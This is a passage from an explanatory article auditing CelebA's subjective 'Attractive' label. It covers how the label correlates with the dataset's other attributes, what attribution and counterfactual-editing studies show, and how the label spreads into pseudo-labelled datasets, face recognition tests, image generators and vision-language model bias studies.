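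Park and He repeated the clustering without "Male" to check whether including it had created the pattern. The pattern persisted, but the new version of the cluster was still imbalanced, with only 255 women among its 21,030 images. No regression on these labels can show what would happen if the same person aged or put on lipstick, because the women in one cluster differ from those in another in many ways.

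### Predicting the label without the picture

A model can predict "Attractive" from the other CelebA labels nearly as well as a network can from the image. Park and He gave XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, only the 39 other labels for each image. Its predictions matched the "Attractive" label for 79% of test images. When they compared a face that had the label with one that didn't, XGBoost scored the face with the label higher 88% of the time.

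Always predicting "Attractive" is correct about 51% of the time, and predicting from sex alone is correct about 70% of the time. A model given the other 39 CelebA labels, which include sex, age group, hair and make-up, reaches 79% accuracy, and a network given the pictures reaches about 81%. Most of the network's accuracy can therefore be achieved from the other labels alone.

The comparison isn't exact. XGBoost's test set had 40,520 images, a fifth of CelebA and twice the size of the official test set. The official split keeps all of a celebrity's pictures in the same set. If Park and He instead divided the images at random, many celebrities appeared in both the training and test sets, which could have raised XGBoost's score somewhat.

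The 39 labels are also human judgements, possibly by the same annotator who decided on "Attractive". Someone who finds a face attractive may be more likely to label it young or oval, and less likely to label its nose big. The labels would then contain information about the annotator's opinion that isn't in the picture. XGBoost's result also doesn't prove that networks use the same attributes, since a network might reach 81% from facial features that correlate with them.

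"Attractive" is clearly not independent of CelebA's other labels. Sex alone is quite informative, with a correlation of about -0.39 between "Male" and "Attractive" in the counts for frontal faces, and XGBoost's success shows that many weakly predictive attributes together predict the label well. Böhlen and colleagues examined the same labels and called "Attractive" "by and large an independent feature". They are right that no single attribute settles whether a face has the label, but they relied on a map of which labels occur together and a decision tree trained on part of the data. The tree tested at most five attributes of each face, and they do not report its accuracy.

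### Which attributes raise and lower the prediction

To see how XGBoost used each label, Park and He applied SHAP, a feature attribution method. SHAP starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that average and the output for a particular face among the face's attributes:

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{39} \phi_j$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's score for the face, $\phi_0$ is the average score and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of attribute $j$. SHAP finds each contribution by adding the attributes one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the score changes when attribute $j$ is added. An absent attribute can also contribute, so a lack of lipstick may lower a face's score.

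In the model for both sexes, "Young", lipstick, heavy make-up, smiling and an oval face generally raised the score. "Male", chubbiness, a double chin, eyeglasses, a big nose, grey hair and a receding hairline lowered it.

Park and He also trained separate models for women and men, without the "Male" label, and found that some attributes worked in opposite directions:

| Attribute | Model for female faces | Model for male faces |
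|---|---|---|
| Smiling | Raises the score | Lowers it |
| Oval face | Raises the score | Lowers it |
| Lipstick | Raises the score | Lowers it |
| Heavy make-up | Raises the score | Raises it |
| Chubby | Lowers the score | Neutral or slightly raises it |
| Pale skin | Mostly raises the score | Small and mixed |

A single model for both sexes would not describe either very well. But few men in CelebA wear lipstick or heavy make-up, so the results for men on those two attributes come from unusual pictures. Lipstick and heavy make-up also occur together so often that SHAP can't reliably separate their contributions to the prediction.

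The SHAP result for pale skin doesn't match the regression, in which the pale-skin cluster has a much larger advantage over the baseline for men than for women. The regression compares groups of images, while SHAP divides up individual scores and measures them against a different average in each model. Because of the mismatch, Park and He don't treat either result as an explanation of the other.

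In *CAST*, Robbins, Zhou and colleagues used a model to assign attributes to WebFace42M, a very large collection of face pictures from the web. The attributes have the same names as CelebA's, so the model probably learned them from CelebA. Its "Attractive" scores correlated at 0.72 with lipstick, 0.70 with heavy make-up, 0.57 with "Young" and -0.53 with both "Male" and "Chubby".

They also correlated at -0.49 with "Blurry", which describes the photograph, not the person. The low rates of the "Attractive" label in the cluster of narrow eyes and blurry pictures suggest a similar pattern in CelebA's labels. A classifier probably learns, in part, to give the label to good photographs.

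Attributes assigned by a model can also correlate more strongly than labels assigned by people. In CelebA, chubbiness and double chin correlate at 0.53, and goatees and sideburns at 0.51. In WebFace42M, the same pairs correlate at 0.87 and 0.94. The datasets contain different pictures, and graded scores tend to correlate more strongly than yes-or-no labels, which could explain the gap. But a model that partly confuses two attributes would also raise their correlation, and its "Attractive" score would be harder to distinguish from a score for youth or make-up.

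### Accuracy by age and sex

For the last stage of their audit, Park and He trained a network on the pictures themselves. They used ResNet-18, a fairly small standard design, and divided the test images by the "Young" and "Male" labels:

| Group | Accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Young women | 81.2% | 0.950 |
| Young men | 77.2% | 0.800 |
| Older women | 80.3% | 0.803 |
| Older men | 92.0% | 0.398 |

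The network seems most accurate on older men, at 92%, but very few of them are labelled attractive. Park and He don't give the exact share. The closest figure is 9.9%, for men in the ageing and masculine cluster. If that holds for older men generally, always answering no would be right about 90% of the time, and the network would improve on that by about two points.

Average precision measures how well a model ranks faces that have the label above faces that don't. Ranking at random gives a score about equal to the base rate. The 0.398 for older men is the lowest in the table, but if their base rate is near 10%, it is about four times what chance would give. The network can therefore rank older men by how likely they are to have the label, even though it may rarely predict the label for any of them.

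The same caution applies to the network's 81.2% accuracy on young women. If about 75% of them carry the label, as in the youthful cluster, always answering yes would be right 75% of the time, and the network improves on that by about six points. Much of a classifier's overall success comes from telling these groups apart, and it is considerably worse at predicting which young women carry the label.

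### Where the network responds

Park and He used Grad-CAM, which draws heatmaps, to find which parts of a picture raised the "Attractive" score. The last image-processing layer of a network produces many small grids of numbers, each responding to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much an increase in it would raise the score, then adds the grids together. For ResNet-18, the resulting map is only seven cells by seven, so it can show whether the forehead or the mouth raised the score, but not much finer detail.

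Each group's map was an average over its 64 highest-scoring images. The map for young women was strongest around the nose and mouth, and the map for older women was similar. The map for young men was strongest at the forehead and mouth, and the map for older men was strongest mainly at the upper forehead.

The maps are too weak to show that the network scores women by their facial features and older men by their hairlines. They describe the 64 faces the network scored highest, not typical members of each group. Park and He also retrained only the last layer of a network that had been trained on everyday objects, so it could not develop visual features suited to faces.

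In a standard ResNet-18, only an averaging step and the final layer come after the grids, so Grad-CAM gives each grid the same relative weight for every face. The maps therefore differ between groups because the pictures differ, not because the network has a separate rule for each group.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 20 networks on a high-resolution subset of CelebA and compared each attribute's heatmap with the one for "Male". They scored identical maps 1 and maps with no overlap 0. Scores for the other attributes ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. The networks apparently predicted lipstick partly from the eyes, nose and hair, much as they predicted sex.

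"Attractive" is not among the five attributes discussed in detail, so its score is known only to lie between 0.63 and 0.94. Attributes more closely correlated with "Male" generally had higher scores, but the trend is too loose to narrow the range much. For example, wavy hair (correlation 0.37) scored 0.65, and moustaches (correlation 0.51) scored 0.90.

Even a high score wouldn't prove that a network uses sex to predict an attribute. Eyeglasses scored 0.86, although they have little to do with sex in CelebA. To find out why, Serianni and colleagues trained separate networks on faces with and without glasses. When glasses covered the eyes, the heatmap for "Male" moved to the mouth. The original networks had been using the eye region for two different purposes, which a heatmap can't show.

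### Changing one feature at a time

A more direct test is to alter one feature of a face and see whether the prediction changes. Dash and colleagues did this with a two-part generative network. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a generator rebuilds the picture from that list and a set of attributes. Changing an attribute from "not pale" to "pale" before rebuilding should produce the same face with paler skin.

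They took 10,000 test images, made up to seven edits of each, and ran the results through a classifier trained on "Attractive". The rebuilt pictures are imperfect, so they compared each edited face with an unedited rebuilt version instead of the original photograph. As a measure of bias, they subtracted the share of faces that changed from yes to no from the share that changed from no to yes:

| Edit | Answers that change | Share of changes from no to yes | Net effect in percentage points |
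|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror the picture | 7% | 44% | -0.9 |
| Increase brightness | 19% | 50% | -0.1 |
| Bangs | 11% | 53% | +0.5 |
| Black hair | 10% | 59% | +1.8 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18% | 94% | +15.8 |
| Brown hair | 10% | 70% | +4.1 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 19% | 94% | +16.4 |
| Blond hair | 12% | 41% | -2.0 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 16% | 74% | +7.3 |

Hair colour alone made little difference, but adding pale skin raised the net effect by 9 to 14 points. For blond hair with pale skin, the paper's text describes 74% of the changes as going from attractive to not attractive, but its table shows a positive net effect. The text probably has the direction reversed, because the table fits the rest of the paper's argument.

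The first two rows serve as checks. Mirroring a picture doesn't change how attractive the face is, yet it changed 7% of the classifier's predictions, as one would expect if many faces lie close to the dividing line. Brightening the whole picture changed as many predictions as pale skin did, but equally often in both directions, so the classifier's bias toward pale skin isn't just a bias toward bright pictures.

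Dash and colleagues also ranked the attributes by how much adding each one changed the prediction. Pale skin moved it most towards "Attractive", and baldness moved it most away. The ranking leaves out "Male", "Young" and "Blurry". They did not edit sex because perceptions of gender are socially inconsistent. That is reasonable, but it leaves the attribute of most interest here untested.

These edits come closer to showing cause and effect than the regression or SHAP if each edit changes only what it is supposed to, which is hard to guarantee. The generator learned what "pale" looks like from CelebA, where pale skin may often go with make-up or studio lighting, so it may have added those too. In a separate check, people found the edited pictures as realistic as the unedited ones, but a realistic picture can still contain unintended changes. Dash and colleagues describe the method as an early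 prototype that isn't suitable for deployment.

They then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a face and its paler version differently. The net effect for black hair with pale skin fell to 3.2 points, and for brown hair with pale skin to 1.2. Accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. The classifier could evidently match the labels almost as well without this preference, but only about 4% of CelebA's faces carry the "Pale Skin" label, so removing the preference was unlikely to lower accuracy much.

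Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, worked in the opposite direction. They did not choose a feature to edit. They let the computer alter a face until the classifier changed its answer, then examined what had changed. If $z$ is the list of numbers from which a generator $G$ builds the face and $f$ is the classifier, each step moves $z$ a little in the direction that raises the score fastest:

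$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z f(G(z))$$

The step size is $\eta$. Changing $z$ tends to produce another realistic face, whereas changing pixels directly could fool the classifier with alterations too small to notice. Goldwasser and Hooker then used models of CelebA's other attributes to measure how the two faces differed. The largest changes were in weight, nose slenderness, make-up and lipstick, much the same list as SHAP produced from the labels alone.

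The agreement is encouraging because the two methods have little in common, but they share a weakness. If the altered face looks more feminine, a model trained on CelebA will probably predict more lipstick, even if the lips haven't changed. Someone would have to look at the altered faces to check whether they have.

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested a classifier trained on CelebA on images from eight generators, which were asked for 50 pictures each of "a very attractive person" and "a plain-looking person". The classifier gave the attractive group a higher average score for seven of the eight generators, so it had learned something that agrees with how these generators depict attractiveness. But the generators may well make attractive people younger and more heavily made up, and a classifier that had learned only youth and make-up would then also score the attractive group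 higher. Asking the generators for attractive and plain people of the same age and sex, both without make-up, would be much more informative.

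## How the label reaches other datasets and models

Researchers who need labels for a new collection of face photographs sometimes generate them with a classifier trained on CelebA and treat them as ground truth. These labels, known as pseudo-labels, carry over whatever the classifier learned from CelebA's annotators and add the classifier's own mistakes.

### An early case

Wang, He and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-task Deep Neural Network for Joint Face Recognition and Facial Attribute Prediction*, trained one network both to recognise people and to predict facial attributes. Yu explains in *Your face is average. According to that guy*, a blog post for the IT University of Copenhagen, that existing face collections had too few attribute labels, so the team ran an off-the-shelf predictor trained on CelebA over another collection, CASIA-WebFace, and used the majority answer for each attribute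 as the "ground-truth" label.

Yu doesn't explain which votes were counted to get the majority. A single predictor normally gives one answer per image, so the vote may have been over all the pictures of a person. In that case, a judgement like "Attractive", which in CelebA often varies between pictures of the same celebrity, would have become a fixed trait of the person. Yu mentions "attractive" as one of CelebA's labels but doesn't say whether Wang and colleagues kept it.

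The team had three people label a sample of photographs from another collection for testing. This was sensible, because a test on more pseudo-labels would have measured only how closely one network's predictions matched another's.

### The MAAD-Face pipeline

In 2020, Terhörst and colleagues used pseudo-labels on a much larger scale and tried to keep only the reliable ones. Their dataset, MAAD-Face, covers 3.3 million photographs of about 9,000 people from VGGFace2, an existing collection for face recognition. It has 47 attributes, and "Attractive" is one of them. They built it in five steps:

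1. They trained a classifier on 80% of the people in CelebA. It never saw the photographs themselves. FaceNet, a face recognition model, first turned each face into 128 numbers, and the classifier learned to predict the attributes from those.
2. They ran the classifier on the remaining 20% of people and had it estimate the reliability of each answer.
3. For each attribute, they chose a reliability threshold. Answers above it had to be more than 90% accurate on CelebA, averaged over "yes" and "no" labels, and at least half of the VGGFace2 photographs had to score above it. They dropped any attribute that couldn't meet both conditions.
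4. They ran the classifier on VGGFace2 and recorded 1 for yes, -1 for no and 0, meaning undefined, for answers below the threshold.
5. They did the same with a second source, a collection called LFW. Where both sources had an attribute, they kept the answer with the higher expected accuracy.

The reliability estimate comes from running the classifier 100 times on the same face, each time with a different random half of its units switched off. If $x_i$ is the probability that pass $i$ gives to the predicted answer and $m$ is the number of passes, the reliability is

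$$\frac{1-\alpha}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} x_i \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |x_i - x_j|$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. The first term rewards confident answers, and the second penalises passes that disagree. A face that gets 0.75 on every pass scores 0.375. A face that gets 0.95 on half the passes and 0.55 on the other half has the same average but scores only 0.275.

All of this measures how well the classifier predicts CelebA's labels, so a prediction that repeats a bias the annotators shared counts as correct and will probably pass the filter.

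LFW's labels came from an older classifier's scores, without such a filter. When Terhörst and colleagues had people check the labels, most of the images labeled "Attractive Man" turned out to show women.

### How discarding faces creates agreement

The three evaluators who checked CelebA's "Attractive" labels agreed more often with MAAD-Face's. The filter could produce most of that improvement without making a single judgement more objective. Take 1,000 imaginary faces:

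| Faces | Viewers who find them attractive | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | Keeps them as "yes" |
| 200 | 60% | Discards them |
| 200 | 40% | Discards them |
| 300 | 5% | Keeps them as "no" |

If every face gets the majority's answer, a randomly chosen viewer agrees with 81% of the labels. After the filter removes the 400 divisive faces, the viewer agrees with 95% of the remaining labels. Agreement rises only because those faces were removed, and viewers still disagree about them as much as before.

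The evaluators' results for other attributes support this explanation. The filter seems to have helped most where people disagree and not at all where they don't:

| Attribute | Evaluators agree with CelebA | Evaluators agree with MAAD-Face |
|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" | 81% | 100% |
| "Young" | 75% | 99% |
| Rosy cheeks | 78% | 99% |
| Big nose | 79% | 97% |
| "Male" | 100% | 99% |
| Eyeglasses | 96% | 90% |
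| Hat | 100% | 92% |
| Earrings | 93% | 83% |

These figures suggest that attractiveness is more objective than whether someone is wearing a hat, which few people would agree with. Hats and glasses have few borderline cases to remove, so the classifier's mistakes lower the agreement. FaceNet may also make hats and glasses harder to predict, because a model that recognises people works better if it ignores what they are wearing. With 100 images per attribute, differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 75% to 99% is far too large to be chance.

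The remaining faces are probably those that fit CelebA's pattern most closely, such as young women in make-up labelled attractive and heavy older men labelled not attractive. In their conclusion, Terhörst and colleagues acknowledge more generally that the labels might correlate with the situations in which the classifier is confident. A new model trained without the undefined faces could easily beat the usual 81% on "Attractive", because the test would also leave out the hard cases.

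### Face recognition and "Attractive" faces

A year later, many of the same researchers used these labels to look for bias in face recognition. In *A Comprehensive Study on Face Recognition Biases Beyond Demographics* (2021), Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues tested FaceNet and a second model, ArcFace, on faces with and without each of the 47 attributes.

Both models compare two photographs and accept them as the same person if they are similar enough. With a stricter cut-off, they wrongly accept fewer different-person pairs but wrongly reject more same-person pairs. The table gives the share of same-person pairs rejected when the model wrongly accepts one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 different-person pairs. It also gives the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are equal.

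| Model and setting | "Attractive" faces | Faces labelled not attractive | Relative advantage for "Attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, equal error rate | 6.3% | 7.1% | +11% |
| FaceNet, one in 1,000 | 36.3% | 34.8% | -4% |
| FaceNet, one in 10,000 | 56.1% | 55.0% | -2% |
| ArcFace, equal error rate | 3.0% | 4.3% | +31% |
| ArcFace, one in 1,000 | 5.5% | 8.0% | +32% |
| ArcFace, one in 10,000 | 8.6% | 11.1% | +23% |

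The study concludes that attractiveness makes little difference to FaceNet, contrary to an earlier report, but clearly helps ArcFace. Elsewhere it calls the effect on FaceNet negative, though the small and inconsistent differences don't really support that. Since the two models share a design and training data, the study suggests that their training methods may explain the contrast.

Make-up or photograph quality might explain why ArcFace did better on faces labelled "Attractive", so the result doesn't show that it recognises good-looking people more easily. In MAAD-Face, the label goes together with lipstick, heavy make-up and youth, and ArcFace also did 28% better on faces with heavy make-up. Youth and sex alone can't explain the advantage, because ArcFace did worse on young faces and on women's faces. Classifiers also tend to give the label to sharp pictures. The study compares each group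 with random samples of the same size, but this only rules out an effect of the number of images.

At the one-in-1,000 setting, FaceNet rejected about 32% of genuine pairs in the random samples, fewer than in either the "Attractive" group or its opposite. This is probably because faces within each group resemble one another more than random faces do, so different people are harder to tell apart and the cut-off has to be stricter. Part of any difference between the groups may therefore come from how varied their members are.

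The study's test of FaceNet is also partly circular, because it relies on "Attractive" labels that the classifier predicted from numbers FaceNet supplied. Faces that FaceNet represents poorly may have been more likely to be labelled undefined and so left out of the comparison. ArcFace was not used to produce the labels, which is another possible reason for the contrast between the two models.

### "Attractive" as an editing control

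CelebA's labels also give people a way to control image generators. Researchers can use the labels to find a direction $n$ in which an attribute becomes stronger, then move a generated face's list of numbers, $z$, along it:

$$z_{\text{new}} = z + s\,n$$

A larger $s$ produces a bigger change. In principle, this works for any of the forty attributes. Goldwasser and Hooker in effect used "Attractive" as an editing control when they altered faces to raise a classifier's score. Their edits also changed the faces' apparent weight and make-up.

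Such side effects are common. *A comprehensive survey on semantic facial attribute editing using generative adversarial networks* (2022) calls the problem attribute entanglement and gives the example of a model that adds glasses when used to make someone look older. Some entanglement reflects biology, and some comes from biases in the training data.

AttGAN, an editing system trained on CelebA, was designed to change only the requested attribute, with a classifier checking the result. *Covering up bias in CelebA-like datasets with Markov blankets* (2019) found that it still changed other attributes. Making a face less "Male" added long hair and make-up, and making the hair blond also produced blue eyes and longer hair.

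One remedy is to subtract the unwanted part of a direction. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019) found that the directions for age and gender overlapped, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.42 on two different measures. If $n_a$ is the direction for age and $n_g$ the direction for gender, both of length 1, the corrected direction is

$$n_a - (n_a \cdot n_g)\,n_g$$

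Moving along it makes a face older without making it more masculine. The same method added eyeglasses while leaving both age and gender alone.

It is much less clear what to subtract from the "Attractive" direction than from the eyeglasses direction, where the glasses are clearly the intended change and the wrinkles are a side effect. Youth, make-up and a slim face may be side effects of an "Attractive" edit, or they may be most of what the annotators meant. Subtracting all of them would leave a direction that is hard to name, and edits along it might no longer raise the classifier's score much.

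*Semi-supervised Image Attribute Editing using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) warns that mistakes in CelebA's labels may also affect generators that learn from them. An experiment in the paper on smiles, hair colour, eyeglasses and beards turned up images that CelebA labels as having an attribute, most of which don't visibly have it.

### Measuring generators with the label

The label can also affect research on generators that never use it. For *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, researchers trained generators on CelebA's photographs without any labels, to see whether attributes became more or less common in the output than in the data. They produced 10,000 faces at a time and used a CelebA-trained classifier to label both these and real photographs. The shift in an attribute $C$ is the difference between the two shares:

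$$\left|\,P_{\text{generated}}(C) - P_{\text{real}}(C)\,\right|$$

For the largest generator, the average shift was 3.25 percentage points among attributes classed as lying on a spectrum, including "Attractive", "Young" and "Smiling", and 0.71 among those classed as closer to yes-or-no, such as eyeglasses and baldness. Sampling error alone would move an evenly split attribute by only about half a point. A smaller generator and BigGAN, an older design, had larger shifts.

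This doesn't necessarily mean that generators distort attractiveness more than eyeglasses, because many more faces score close to the classifier's cut-off for "Attractive" than for "Eyeglasses". Suppose generated faces score 0.3 higher than real ones on both attributes. If the density of scores at the cut-off is 0.1 for "Attractive", the share of positive answers rises by about 3 points. If the density is 0.005 for "Eyeglasses", the share rises by about 0.15 points.

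The researchers make this point themselves. They also report that the spectrum attributes are mostly the ones on which Wu and colleagues' two annotators often disagreed. This is partly because they sorted the attributes by the density at the cut-off and chose the dividing value to fit the annotators' disagreements. But people agree well about whether a mouth is slightly open, which counts as a spectrum attribute, and poorly about pale skin, which doesn't.

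A study that reports a small shift in attractiveness may be reporting a change in lighting or sharpness. To check this, people would have to rate a sample of the real and generated faces without knowing which were which.

### Models that never learned the label

General-purpose models can learn to favour attractive faces from sources other than CelebA. They are trained on text and pictures from the web, where people often comment on one another's looks. If such a model's preferences match CelebA's labels, that is not evidence that they came from CelebA, because the annotators and people on the web may share some tastes.

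The available evidence suggests that LLaVA-NeXT and Llama 3.2-Vision, two open general-purpose models, learned to judge attractiveness separately from CelebA's labels. They matched far fewer of the "Attractive" labels than classifiers trained on CelebA do, and they should have done better if they had learned those labels. Llama was not especially good at the other attributes either, averaging 77%. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two models may simply use a different cutoff between yes and no.

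A better test would use CelebA faces on which a large, varied panel disagrees with the label. A model that had inherited the label would tend to match it on these faces, while one that had learned from the web would probably match the panel's judgments.

*Beauty and the Bias* (2025) tests whether a model's preference affects its decisions. The experiment uses seven open models, including Gemma 3, Qwen2 and Pixtral. In each of 91 scenarios, the model sees a photograph of a face and chooses between two answers to a question about it. The experiment excludes models that run on a company's servers, such as GPT-4, because the photo collections don't allow their images to be used with such models. GPT-4 also often refuses to answer when the picture shows a single face.

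A forced choice can reveal even a small bias, but it doesn't measure the bias's size well. Suppose a model gives one of two answers a probability of 0.49 for a plain face and 0.51 for an attractive one. If it always picks the more likely answer, its choice changes even though the probabilities differ by only 0.02. Researchers can read these probabilities from open models, and they would better show the size of the effect.

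Some research on image generation uses CelebA's "Attractive" label to measure attractiveness. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, both from 2026, use a model that predicts the label, and report the effects named in their titles. A reward model scores pictures by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use these scores to train and rank generators. If a reward model gives attractive faces higher scores, it could lead generators to produce more of them. Part of the evidence in both papers depends on the judgments of CelebA's annotators, but this doesn't mean that the generators or reward models learned anything from CelebA.

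### A newer dataset asks again

Researchers are still collecting attractiveness labels. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for testing whether fair models stay fair when the style of the pictures changes. It has 100,000 faces in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and its "Appearance" attribute labels each face as attractive, average or unattractive. All 30,000 photographs come from CelebA, so they now have two attractiveness labels. Lin and colleagues used CelebA's labels as a reference but don't explain how, so the new labels may not be fully independent of the old ones.

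The documentation is better than CelebA's. Lin and colleagues report that 66 paid and trained annotators labelled the images, at least three people labelled each one, the majority decided the label, and a team of five checked samples. With the middle option, annotators also don't have to decide whether an ordinary face is attractive. The reported total of about 12.6 million answers matches three people giving 42 answers on each of 100,000 images, so few images can have had more than three annotators.

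Three annotators are few for a matter of taste, and with three options to choose from, they can all disagree. If 30% of annotators would call a face attractive, 50% average and 20% unattractive, three of them would give three different answers 18% of the time. Lin and colleagues don't mention a rule for such ties.

The written criteria also leave "Appearance" undefined. They define short hair as hair that doesn't reach below the chin and count a headscarf as a hat, but for appearance they only list the three options. The criteria come from the instructions that Lin and colleagues gave to four language models, whose answers they scored against the human labels as ground truth. Under those instructions, a model had to answer "2" for any attribute it couldn't determine. For most attributes "2" means no, but for appearance it means average, so the same answer covers both average faces and faces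 whose appearance the model couldn't determine.
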